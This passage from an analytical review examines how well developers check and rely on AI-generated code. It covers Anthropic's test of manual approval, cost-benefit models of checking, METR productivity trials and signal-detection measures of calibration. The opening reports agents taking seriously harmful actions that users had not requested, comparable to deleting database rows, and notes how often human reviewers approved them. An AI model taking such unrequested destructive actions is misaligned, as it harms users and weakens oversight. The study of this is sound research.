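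Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This is much stronger evidence of careless approval than the 97%, because it can't be explained by most requests being safe. In his blog post on the results, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely.

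The fall from 17% to 5% is what we would expect if approving prompts became a habit. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same person early and late in a session. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was random. If it wasn't, testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 of them before the dangerous one appeared. Even the early rate was low, so long sessions can't be the main reason that testers missed the command.

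Testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, because they used an environment built for the study and had no project of their own to lose. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, which is often reasonable. A tester who approved a destructive command in the study environment might have refused it on her employer's systems. But knowing that someone was evaluating them could also have made testers more careful than usual.

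Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Harmful actions therefore get past manual approval outside the laboratory too, but flagged sessions aren't typical, so this percentage doesn't apply to Claude Code use in general.

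People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action allowed 94% of the actions their task required and 40% of those that went beyond it. They evidently paid attention to the consequences, approving 88% of requests to phone the airport about a flight but only 21% of requests to announce publicly that the user was travelling.

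Yan's participants rejected about 60% of the unrequested actions, while those in Anthropic's test rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Yan's participants had an easier task because each prompt described the action in plain language, there were only 18 prompts, and 7 of the actions went beyond the task. A developer who has approved dozens of harmless commands in a row has much less reason to expect a bad one. The two studies also had different participants and different definitions of a wrong approval, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of clearer prompts alone.

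Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish a low figure for human review. In the same post, it announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would use an automatic check instead of asking the user, and the worse people are at reviewing actions, the stronger the case for that change. An outside vendor ran the test sessions, which reduces this concern, but no independent group has repeated the test. The average also doesn't show how developers differ. Anthropic conceded in an earlier post that the automatic check is "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

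Finally, the testers were judging commands, not code. A developer may approve an agent's requests with little scrutiny because she plans to inspect the result later, and 73.9% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they manually review an agent's changes. A later review does little to protect her from a command that deletes a database, but it could still catch a coding error such as the extra night in the hotel bill. Measuring how well developers spot such errors requires separate tests with faults planted in the code.

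## Can a developer distrust AI code and still be right to use it?

A developer can reasonably use AI code she distrusts if checking it takes less time than the code saves and the check finds most of the errors. She can also be right to skip the check when errors are rare and easy to fix. So developers who say they distrust AI code can use it heavily without contradicting themselves. But they can misjudge how much time the code saves, or rely on checks that miss too many errors.

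### A simple model of checking

Suppose a developer can either write a piece of code herself or use a version that an AI tool has suggested. Her best choice depends on five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the code is correct | 0.7 or 0.97 |
| B | Time saved if it is correct | 10 minutes |
| L | Loss from an error she doesn't detect | 60 or 600 minutes |
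| V | Cost of checking | 3 minutes |
| d | Chance that a check finds an error, if there is one | 0.9 |

Writing the code herself counts as zero. If she uses the AI's version unchecked, she saves B when it is correct and loses L when it isn't. On average, unchecked use is worth:

pB − (1 − p)L

If she checks the code, she pays V every time. When the check finds an error, she writes the code herself and has lost only the cost of the check. When it misses one, she still loses L. Checked use is therefore worth:

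pB − V − (1 − p)(1 − d)L

Subtracting the value of unchecked use from this leaves (1 − p)dL − V, so checking is worthwhile when the average loss it prevents, (1 − p)dL, is greater than the effort it takes, V.

| Chance correct | Loss from an error | Unchecked use | Checked use | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60 minutes | −11 | 2.2 | Use it and check |
| 97% | 60 minutes | 7.9 | 6.5 | Use it without checking |
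| 97% | 600 minutes | −8.3 | 4.9 | Use it and check |

A developer whose tool is wrong three times in ten has good reason to say in a survey that she distrusts it. She would lose an average of 11 minutes per suggestion by using its code unchecked, but she gains 2.2 minutes by checking it first. If the tool is right 97% of the time and an error wastes an hour, a three-minute check prevents an average loss of only 1.6 minutes, so she should skip it. The check is worth doing if an error wastes ten hours, because it then prevents an average loss of 16.2 minutes.

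If the loss is 60 minutes, she should write the code herself when the tool is right less than 56% of the time, check the tool's code when it is right between 56% and 94% of the time, and use it unchecked above that. If the loss is 600 minutes, the two thresholds rise to 90% and 99.4%. A developer could therefore be right to check every line the tool writes for a payment system but use its code for a one-off chart unchecked.

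The model assumes that the developer's own code has no bugs. Since it may have some, L should be the extra loss from using the AI's version. The model also leaves out checks that wrongly reject good code and the chance to repair a faulty suggestion instead of starting again. Including these details would move the thresholds, but it can still be sensible to use code one distrusts, or to skip a check. Whether a developer's reliance is calibrated depends on how accurately she judges the five quantities and whether she is free to act on them.

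### Misjudged benefits

Developers can be badly wrong about B, the time they save. The best evidence is a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to complete 246 real tasks on large, mature projects to which they had contributed for five years on average.

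Developers listed their tasks in advance and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and versions of Anthropic's Claude from before mid-2025. The developers recorded how long they spent on each task, including time spent on any changes after a colleague's review.

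| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured in the trial | 19% more |

With so few developers, the measured effect is uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. Even the lower end is a slowdown, but the developers believed AI had sped them up by 20%.

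The developers judged time reasonably well in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), and the times they wrote down showed almost the same slowdown as screen recordings did. But a developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, so she can't compare the two times to estimate how much AI saved.

These developers lost time by using AI even though they checked its code and rejected much of it, as someone who distrusts a tool should. Carelessness does not explain the result either. They accepted fewer than 44% of the outputs Cursor generated for them. Three quarters said they read every line of AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In the recorded tasks where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The pull requests seemed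 about as good with AI as without it.

In the model, developers can lose time by using an unreliable tool, even if they check its code. If the tool in the first row of the example were right only 44% of the time, a developer who checked its suggestions would lose about two minutes on each one. This is only an illustration, because developers may reject correct code and accept code that needs work.

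There are more favourable explanations for why the developers kept using AI. Some found it less tiring, and 69% continued to use Cursor after the study. Using AI may still be the right choice for a developer who values the saved effort more than the lost time. Several also said they sometimes used AI more than was productive because they were in the study. Becker and colleagues warn against assuming the same slowdown in other settings, because these developers knew their projects unusually well and lost more time on the tasks they found most familiar.

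### The results with newer tools

The slowdown result is from early 2025 and doesn't describe current tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial that began in August 2025, when developers were moving to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial included 10 developers from the first trial and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks.

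According to METR (2026), the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes a speed-up. The returning group's estimate moved from a clear slowdown to a probable speed-up, although *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes it as "essentially unchanged".

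The true gain was probably larger, because developers kept the tasks best suited to AI out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Other developers declined to take part, and one participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to work without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

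For these reasons, METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change, although it thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026. Many developers expected so much from AI that they refused to give it up for half their tasks, even at $50 an hour. Their refusal is strong evidence that they rely heavily on AI, but weaker evidence that they judge its benefit correctly, since the first group had been confident too.

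Models have continued to improve. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model, using one of two Claude models assigned at random. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it doesn't measure the total time saved. But it suggests that estimates of B go out of date quickly, and that a developer who formed her opinion on an older model may now underrate the tool.

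Time saved can also differ from value gained. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of days, even though her project hardly needs one. Counting all the time saved as B would overstate what she gained.

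Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

### What "checking" consists of

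Whether doubtful code is worth using also depends on d, the chance that a check finds an error. In the first row of the example, a three-minute check has to catch at least 78% of errors to break even. If it catches only 30%, using the code with this check loses 8.6 minutes per suggestion instead of gaining 2.2. A developer who wrongly believes that her check is thorough would not notice this loss.

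Many checks are informal. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed accounts from 527 researchers who write code, most of them at American universities. Each researcher described one recent task and how they had decided whether the AI's output was acceptable. Of these, 52.8% said they had run the code, but only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person.

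Running code catches some errors much better than others. If the hotel booking function crashes, the developer will notice at once. If it counts one night too many, she will notice only if she has worked out the right answer herself. Researchers often can't do this, because they write programs to find results they don't already know.

The figure for automated tests is low partly because O'Brien and colleagues counted a phrase such as "I tested the suggestion" as running the code unless the person clearly meant a set of automated tests. They also counted only what people wrote down, and someone describing a task from memory may leave out a routine step. The percentages may not apply to professional developers, whose code usually gets more testing and review than scientists' code does.

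It is more troubling that the researchers' confidence in their ability to evaluate the output was not reliably linked to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. If that is also true of developers elsewhere, someone who glances at the output may feel as safe as someone who tests it properly, and will have a poor idea of d. The less experienced programmers also rated the tool's ability to do the task above their own, which makes it harder for them to know what to look for.

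Researchers know less about how professionals check AI code. Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, have surveyed 163 software professionals in Finland and plan to interview 20 to 50 people. They list methods from earlier work, such as reading the code, running it, using tools that look for mistakes automatically, consulting documentation and judging whether the code looks familiar. Developers can also ask an AI to criticise or test the code. These methods differ greatly in how much effort they take and which mistakes they can find.

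The Finnish questionnaire defined validation as anything meant to increase the user's confidence that the code does what they intended, so a check can succeed by that definition even if it can't find an error. A developer can read the hotel function, recognise a common way of subtracting dates and move on more confident, while the function still counts the extra night.

*How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also gives evidence that people using AI put considerable effort into checking. In the study, 76 programmers, mostly recruited from university courses, completed a short task and then labelled recordings of their own work. Those who used AI focused more on evaluating and verifying results than those who didn't. The groups weren't random, since people who rarely used AI went into the group without it. The results were also easy to check because they were visible,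 such as a new entry in a database. The study therefore shows that AI users check when checking is easy, but not that they would find a hidden fault.

### Deadlines, mandates and the cost of review

Developers may skip checks that save time on average, even when they judge the risks correctly. Before a deadline, a minute now can be worth more than a minute later, and checking takes time now to save time later. In the last row of the example, the check takes 3 minutes and prevents an average loss of 16.2 minutes. A developer would have reason to skip it only if a minute before the deadline were worth more to her than 5.4 minutes afterwards, which can happen on the day of a release.

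The developer may also bear only part of the loss. If nine tenths of a 600-minute error falls on colleagues or customers, the check saves her just 1.6 minutes on average, so she does better personally by skipping it, even though it would be worth doing for everyone together. Her reliance would then be rational for her but harmful overall, and better information about the tool's error rate wouldn't change it.

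Checking AI code can also take up other people's time. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared companies that adopted AI tools at different times, using records of coding, project management and meetings from 718 companies. After companies adopted coding agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. The number of work items the companies completed did not clearly rise, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

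Chen and Stratton trace much of the difference to code review. Reviews took longer, more changes needed revision and reviewers wrote more comments. A developer who measures only how fast she produces code may therefore see a large benefit that is partly offset by the extra work for her reviewers. The additional comments and revisions also suggest that reviewers were really checking the code, although they don't show how many errors got through.

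Määttä and colleagues argue that this creates an incentive to check less. Careful reading can use up the gains expected from the tool, and developers tend to avoid it when their priority is to finish a task. In the model, a developer can always write the code herself if using AI isn't worthwhile. An employer's mandate removes that safeguard, because she may have to use AI even when she thinks it will slow her down.

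Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, followed 43 senior students in a software architecture course who spent a semester building a web application in teams. Students described pressure from unfamiliar technologies, deadlines they couldn't control and an expectation that they would use AI. Some let the AI make design decisions and then accepted code they could no longer evaluate. Because they didn't understand the program they had created, they depended on the AI even more.

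The simple model doesn't capture this because it treats each suggestion separately. When a developer accepts code without understanding it, the next suggestion becomes harder to check, so V rises and d falls. Each skipped check could look sensible on its own, and the developer could still end up unable to check anything. Some of the students recovered, and credited later deadlines and teaching about how to work with AI. The study relies on students' own accounts from one course, so it can't show how common the pattern is among professionals. Cassee and colleagues also report that their multiple-choice survey questions didn't detect the pattern, which emerged only when students described their experience in their own words. Large surveys of developers could miss it for the same reason.

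### Comparing different groups of people

Many claims that developers say one thing and do another are based on a survey of one group and telemetry (automatically recorded usage data) from another. Such data can't show that any individual developer acts against their stated views. For example, the 46% of Stack Overflow respondents who distrusted AI output in 2025 may use it very little, and the volunteers whose agents wrote 55.3% of their committed lines may trust it.

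The same problem can arise within a single group if researchers compare only totals, because surveys count each person once while telemetry gives most weight to the heaviest users. Suppose a company has ten developers. Nine distrust AI and each commit 10 lines of its code in a month, while the tenth trusts it and commits 910. In a survey, 90% of the developers would say they distrust AI. The logs would contain 1,000 lines of AI code, but 91% of them would be from the one developer who trusts it.

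The *Vibe Coding* review compares DORA's 2025 survey, in which most people felt that AI had made them more productive, with data from Faros AI, a company that measures the work of software teams. According to *Vibe Coding*, review times for "the same developers'" pull requests rose steeply in the Faros data. But DORA surveyed volunteers from across the industry, while Faros collects data from its customers' systems, so there is no reason to think the two groups match. Both results could also be true of the same company, since the people who feel faster may not be the ones doing the extra reviewing.

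To show a gap between belief and reality, researchers have to measure both in the same people. METR's 2025 trial is the only study of AI and productivity that METR knows of that has done this with a survey and a field experiment measuring the same quantity. The same 16 developers estimated the time AI saved and recorded the time they spent, so the trial can show that they misjudged the savings. It didn't measure their trust in the code, so it can't show that they relied on AI more than they trusted it.

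Asking the same people about trust and behaviour avoids the problem of comparing different groups. In Sonar's survey, about half of the respondents both had less than full trust in AI code and sometimes committed it unchecked. Under the model, that behaviour is right if the tool is correct 97% of the time and a mistake wastes an hour.

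## How should calibration be measured?

To judge whether developers rely on AI code to the right degree, researchers need to know how often developers accept correct suggestions and how often they accept wrong ones. The overall acceptance rate isn't enough, because it can match the share of suggestions that are correct even when developers accept many wrong ones and reject many correct ones. Measuring both rates requires an independent check of every suggestion, including those that developers reject, and such checks are hard to get for code. The best balance between accepting more correct code and accepting less wrong code also depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

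### Why matching totals is not enough

Suppose a tool makes 200 suggestions to each of two developers. In both cases, 140 are correct and 60 are wrong.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions accepted | 120 of 140 (86%) | 98 of 140 (70%) |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 20 of 60 (33%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| All suggestions accepted | 140 of 200 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
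| Wrong share of accepted code | 20 of 140 (14%) | 42 of 140 (30%) |

Both developers accept 70% of suggestions, the same share that is correct, but only A distinguishes correct suggestions from wrong ones. A accepts 86% of the correct suggestions and 33% of the wrong ones, so the accepted code is wrong less than half as often as the code the tool offers. B accepts 70% of each, so she would do equally well by picking 140 at random. Their totals alone would make both seem perfectly calibrated.

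The share of accepted code that is wrong matters most to whoever uses the software, but it is a poor measure of a developer's judgement because it also depends on the tool. If a newer model got 190 of 200 suggestions right and B still accepted 70% of them at random, she would be expected to take 133 correct suggestions and 7 wrong ones. Only 5% of her accepted code would then be wrong, compared with 14% of A's code from the old model, even though B's judgement had not improved.

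Researchers also sometimes report the share of decisions that were right, counting correct suggestions accepted and wrong ones rejected. A scores 80% on this measure and B scores 58%, but B could raise her score to 70% by accepting everything without looking. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, found a similar effect when explanations were added to the advice. The share of appropriate decisions rose by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the format of the explanations. Yet people overrode 37.7% of wrong advice when it came with explanations and 40.0% when it didn't, a difference small enough to be chance. The explanations seem to have made people follow the advice slightly more often, whether or not it was right.

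### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory is a standard way for psychologists to separate good judgement from a general readiness to say yes. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) explains that, in this theory, a person sorts things into two categories that can look alike. A scowl, for example, may mean anger or just concentration.

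Under this theory, each code suggestion gives the developer some impression of how likely it is to be right. Correct suggestions make a better impression on average than incorrect ones, but the two groups overlap because some wrong code looks tidy and some correct code looks odd. The developer accepts every suggestion whose impression is above some cut-off. Her sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups as she perceives them. Her criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off.

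Both come from the two acceptance rates:

d′ = z(correct-acceptance rate) − z(wrong-acceptance rate)

c = −½ × [z(correct-acceptance rate) + z(wrong-acceptance rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1.

| | z for correct suggestions | z for wrong suggestions | d′ | c |
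|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 1.07 | −0.43 | 1.50 | −0.32 |
| Developer B | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 | −0.52 |

A d′ of 0 means that the developer can't tell correct code from wrong code at all. A negative c means that she leans towards accepting code, and a positive c means that she leans towards rejecting it.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos, using only cases where the person and the AI disagreed. People adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take any.

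Studies differ in what they count as a "hit". For Berger and colleagues, a hit is following correct advice. In *The Vibe-Check Protocol* (2026), a proposal for testing programming students, a hit is spotting a security flaw that the researchers have inserted, and a false alarm is flagging correct code as faulty. By the protocol's definitions, A has a hit rate of 67% and a false-alarm rate of 14%. Her d′ is still 1.50, but her criterion changes from −0.32 to 0.32. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, also use signal detection theory to analyse how people detect inaccurate or unfair AI output.

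Small samples cause two problems. First, if a developer rejects all 10 wrong suggestions in a test, her wrong-acceptance rate is 0% and z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of wrong suggestions accepted and 1 to the total, which gives 0.5 out of 11, or 4.5%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates, uses this correction. Second, the estimate is imprecise even after the correction. With 200 suggestions, the 95% confidence interval for A's d′ runs from about 1.1 to 1.9. With 20 suggestions in the same proportions, it would run from roughly 0.2 to 2.8, which covers both an excellent judge and one who is barely better than chance.

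### Why the best criterion depends on the stakes

A developer with a given sensitivity can still choose a good or a bad cut-off. Suppose, as in the earlier model of checking, that a correct suggestion saves 10 minutes and writing the code herself counts as zero, while the cost of accepting a wrong suggestion varies with the stakes. The best criterion, from the standard formula in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, is then:

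c = ln β ÷ d′, where β = (wrong suggestions ÷ correct suggestions) × (loss ÷ saving)

If an error wastes an hour, β is (60 ÷ 140) × (60 ÷ 10), or 2.57. Its natural logarithm is 0.94, and dividing that by A's d′ of 1.50 gives 0.63. The table shows what A should accept at three levels of risk.

| Loss from a wrong suggestion | Best c | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Acceptance rate |
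|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | −0.57 | 127 of 140 | 26 of 60 | 76% |
| 60 minutes | 0.63 | 77 of 140 | 5 of 60 | 41% |
| 600 minutes | 2.17 | 11 of 140 | about 0.1 of 60 | 6% |

The right acceptance rate for the same developer and tool therefore ranges from 76% to 6%. A's actual choices are almost ideal if she loses 10 minutes to each error. If she loses an hour to each error, she saves 1,200 minutes on correct suggestions and loses 1,200 on wrong ones, so she saves no time overall. With a stricter cut-off, she would save about 460 minutes overall without being any better at spotting errors.

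B has no useful cut-off because she can't tell the two groups apart. She should accept everything if an error wastes less than about 23 minutes and nothing if it wastes more. In practice, a developer would usually check the code more carefully when the stakes are high, which raises d′ but takes time.

The best criterion also depends on how reliable the developer's own code would be. Berger and colleagues show that leaning towards accepting an AI's advice usually improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can worsen them when the person is more accurate.

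### What the developer would have written herself

A developer who accepts a correct suggestion may only be agreeing with what she already meant to type. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for their own answer first, then show the AI's answer and let them change their minds. They discard the cases where both answers agree and calculate two ratios from the rest:

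- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Suppose A had written her own version before seeing each of the 200 suggestions. In 40 of the 140 cases where the tool was right, her version was wrong, and she switched to the tool's code in 22 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 55%. This is far below her correct-acceptance rate of 86%, which mostly reflects cases where her own code was already right. In 45 of the 60 cases where the tool was wrong, her version was right, and she kept it in 36 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 80%.

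Schemmer and colleagues tested the method with about 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations of the AI's advice, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. With explanations, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9% and relative self-reliance fell to 69.5%, but only the rise was statistically significant. Without explanations, then, people switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to correct advice, and mostly stuck to their first answer. This weakens the researchers' interpretation of the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With explanations, people switched to 38.9% of correct advice and 30.5% of wrong advice, so they distinguished between the two at least somewhat.

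The method is common in research on AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which collected people's own answers before showing the AI's, or otherwise split the decision into steps. The method suits code less well, because writing the function first removes most of the reason to use the tool. It may also make developers favour their own version, as people did in Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments when they answered before seeing the aid's answer.

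Agreement between two pieces of code is also harder to judge, because two functions can look different and behave identically, or can both be wrong in different ways. Researchers therefore have to compare what the code does. When a study has no first answer from participants, Berger and colleagues estimate their likely answers from a separate group that worked without AI. A coding study could do the same by having some developers write each function unaided. This would show how often developers in general get a function wrong, but not what a particular developer would have written.

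### Calibration of stated confidence

Researchers can also ask a developer to estimate the probability that a suggestion is correct. Her confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the suggestions she rates at 70% are correct. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, compare this to a weather forecast, where it should rain on 70% of the days with a 70% chance of rain. They study models' confidence, but the same measures work for people.

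A calibration curve plots stated confidence against the share that was actually correct. The expected calibration error summarises the curve in one number, the average gap between the two, with each group of suggestions weighted by its size. Here is an example with the same 200 suggestions:

| Stated confidence | Suggestions | Actually correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40 | 20 (50%) | 5 points |
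| 75% | 60 | 36 (60%) | 15 points |
| 95% | 100 | 84 (84%) | 11 points |

The expected calibration error is (40 × 5 + 60 × 15 + 100 × 11) ÷ 200, or 11 percentage points. All the gaps here show overconfidence, but the measure ignores direction, so researchers should report the direction separately.

A gap of this size can lead a developer to accept suggestions that lose time overall. If correct code saves 10 minutes and an error wastes an hour, a suggestion is worth accepting only if it is at least 86% likely to be correct. This developer would accept all 100 suggestions she rates at 95%, saving 840 minutes on the 84 correct ones and losing 960 on the 16 wrong ones. A developer who gave the same suggestions 60% and accepted them anyway would have judged the code more cautiously but ignored the stakes. Both would have the same acceptance log, but asking for their confidence would show that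 the first misjudged the code and the second ignored the stakes.

A low calibration error doesn't prove good judgement, as Spiess and colleagues warn. Someone who answers "70%" to all 200 suggestions has an error of zero but hasn't distinguished correct code from wrong code. The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for correct code and 0 for wrong code, so lower is better. Always answering 70% gives 0.21. The developer in the table scores 0.2025, which is only about 4% better and falls short of the 5% improvement that Germany's weather service treats as the minimum for a good forecast.

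Another measure, the area under the curve (AUC), covers only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct suggestion received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. With ties counted as half, the developer in the table scores 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used this measure with people who read language models' answers to exam and trivia questions. These people scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' own internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78. Each person rated only 40 answers, too few for a calibration curve, so Steyvers and colleagues calculated calibration error for whole groups. A group can look well calibrated if half its members are overconfident and half are underconfident.

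### Separating two kinds of loss

A developer may get poor results with a tool because she uses it too much or too little, or because she uses it in the wrong places. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure the losses from these two problems separately. They object to labelling every accepted error as over-reliance because this can produce contradictions. In several experiments, people did worse with an AI's help than the AI did alone, which suggests that they should have relied on it more. Yet most of their losses came from accepting its wrong answers, which the usual definition counts as over-reliance.

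Their method compares a person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. Suppose a developer and an AI tool have each written the same 100 functions, and exactly one version of each is correct. Fifty functions are routine, and the tool is right on 45. The other 50 depend on details of the project, and the tool is right on only 15.

Always using the tool gives 60 correct functions and always using her own code gives 40. The better of these, 60, is the baseline. An ideal decision-maker who can see only which kind of function it is would use the tool for routine work and her own code for the rest, and get 45 + 35 = 80. This is the benchmark, and it involves using the tool's version 50% of the time. Three other developers might do the following:

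| | Tool's version used | Correct | Best possible with that much use | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | All 100 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| D | 25 routine, 25 project-specific | 50 | 80 | 0 | 30 |
| E | 40 routine, 30 project-specific | 60 | 72 | 8 | 12 |

Reliance loss is the benchmark minus the best score a developer could get while using the tool as often as she did. Discrimination loss is that best score minus her actual score. D uses the tool exactly as often as she should, but in the wrong places, so she does worse than C, who uses it for everything. C and E get the same number right for different reasons. Telling C to use the tool less could help her if she chose the right cases, whereas D needs to learn where the tool goes wrong. Guo and colleagues also divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is 20 here, to compare different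 tasks.

In one experiment, people answered questions from a US law school admission test with an AI's help. The original paper suggested that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. A reanalysis found that people did follow it slightly too often, but most of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. The task was unsuitable for measuring participants' judgement about when to follow the AI because they had almost no chance to show it.

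The method needs more data than the others. Researchers must have the person's own answer, a value for each outcome, and an estimate of what the ideal decision-maker could have known. That estimate is difficult to make for code because every suggestion is different. Treating each suggestion as unique amounts to judging with hindsight and sets the benchmark too high, while grouping suggestions into a few types sets it too low. Guo and colleagues calculate both benchmarks and use them as upper and lower bounds.

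### How do researchers know that code is correct?

All these measures depend on how each suggestion is judged correct or incorrect. Spiess and colleagues compare two common standards. Requiring an exact match with a reference solution is too strict because it rejects working code that is written differently. Automated tests allow for different solutions, but they may be too few or contain mistakes, and "flaky" tests can both pass and fail on the same code.

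Incomplete tests can make d′ too high or too low. Suppose the tests miss 10 of the 60 wrong suggestions, and A accepted all 10. Researchers would record that she accepted 130 of 150 correct suggestions and 10 of 50 wrong ones, and her d′ would come out at about 2.0 instead of 1.5. If she had accepted the missed errors at the same rate as the other wrong suggestions, it would come out slightly too low, at about 1.4. The first case is the greater worry, because both the tests and the developer can miss a fault that appears only in unusual conditions.

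Code can also be partly correct. A function may return the right answer but leave a database open to attack, so separate verdicts on whether code works and whether it is secure are more informative than one combined label. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) points out that most earlier work on model confidence scored general tasks or whether the code worked, not its security. For the same reason, Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked programmers to give separate judgments of the correctness and completeness of assertions, which are lines of code that check a program's results. One of their example assertions checks the result only when a function returns "true", so it would leave half of the function's behaviour untested even if it were otherwise correct.

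Researchers who plant errors know which code is wrong, but a planted error may be easier or harder to spot than a natural one. Inserting a textbook security flaw into good code leaves the rest of the code unchanged, while a language model's mistake may be a whole function that is consistent and readable but doesn't do what was requested. Kaufman and Murali used mistakes that language models had made. They searched 164 programming problems for ones where models had produced both a correct and an incorrect assertion, so that programmers could judge matched pairs. Only 26 were suitable, and the mistakes came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models.

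The number of errors matters as well as their type. Kaufman and Murali's programmers saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect assertions, and Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews so that an AI with 86% accuracy was wrong half the time. People who see so many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work. Anthropic's test, which had one dangerous command per session, was more realistic in this respect but gave only one observation per tester.

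Later bug fixes can also help show whether code was correct, although they miss unnoticed faults and often arrive after a newer model has replaced the one that wrote the code. Developers probably test code more thoroughly when they distrust it, so they may find more of its bugs and make it look worse than code they trusted. Most importantly, bug fixes exist only for accepted code. They can help estimate how much of that code is wrong, but not how many correct suggestions developers rejected or how many errors they caught. To measure those, researchers have to save the rejected suggestions and test them too.

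### Separate error rates for each model, task and date

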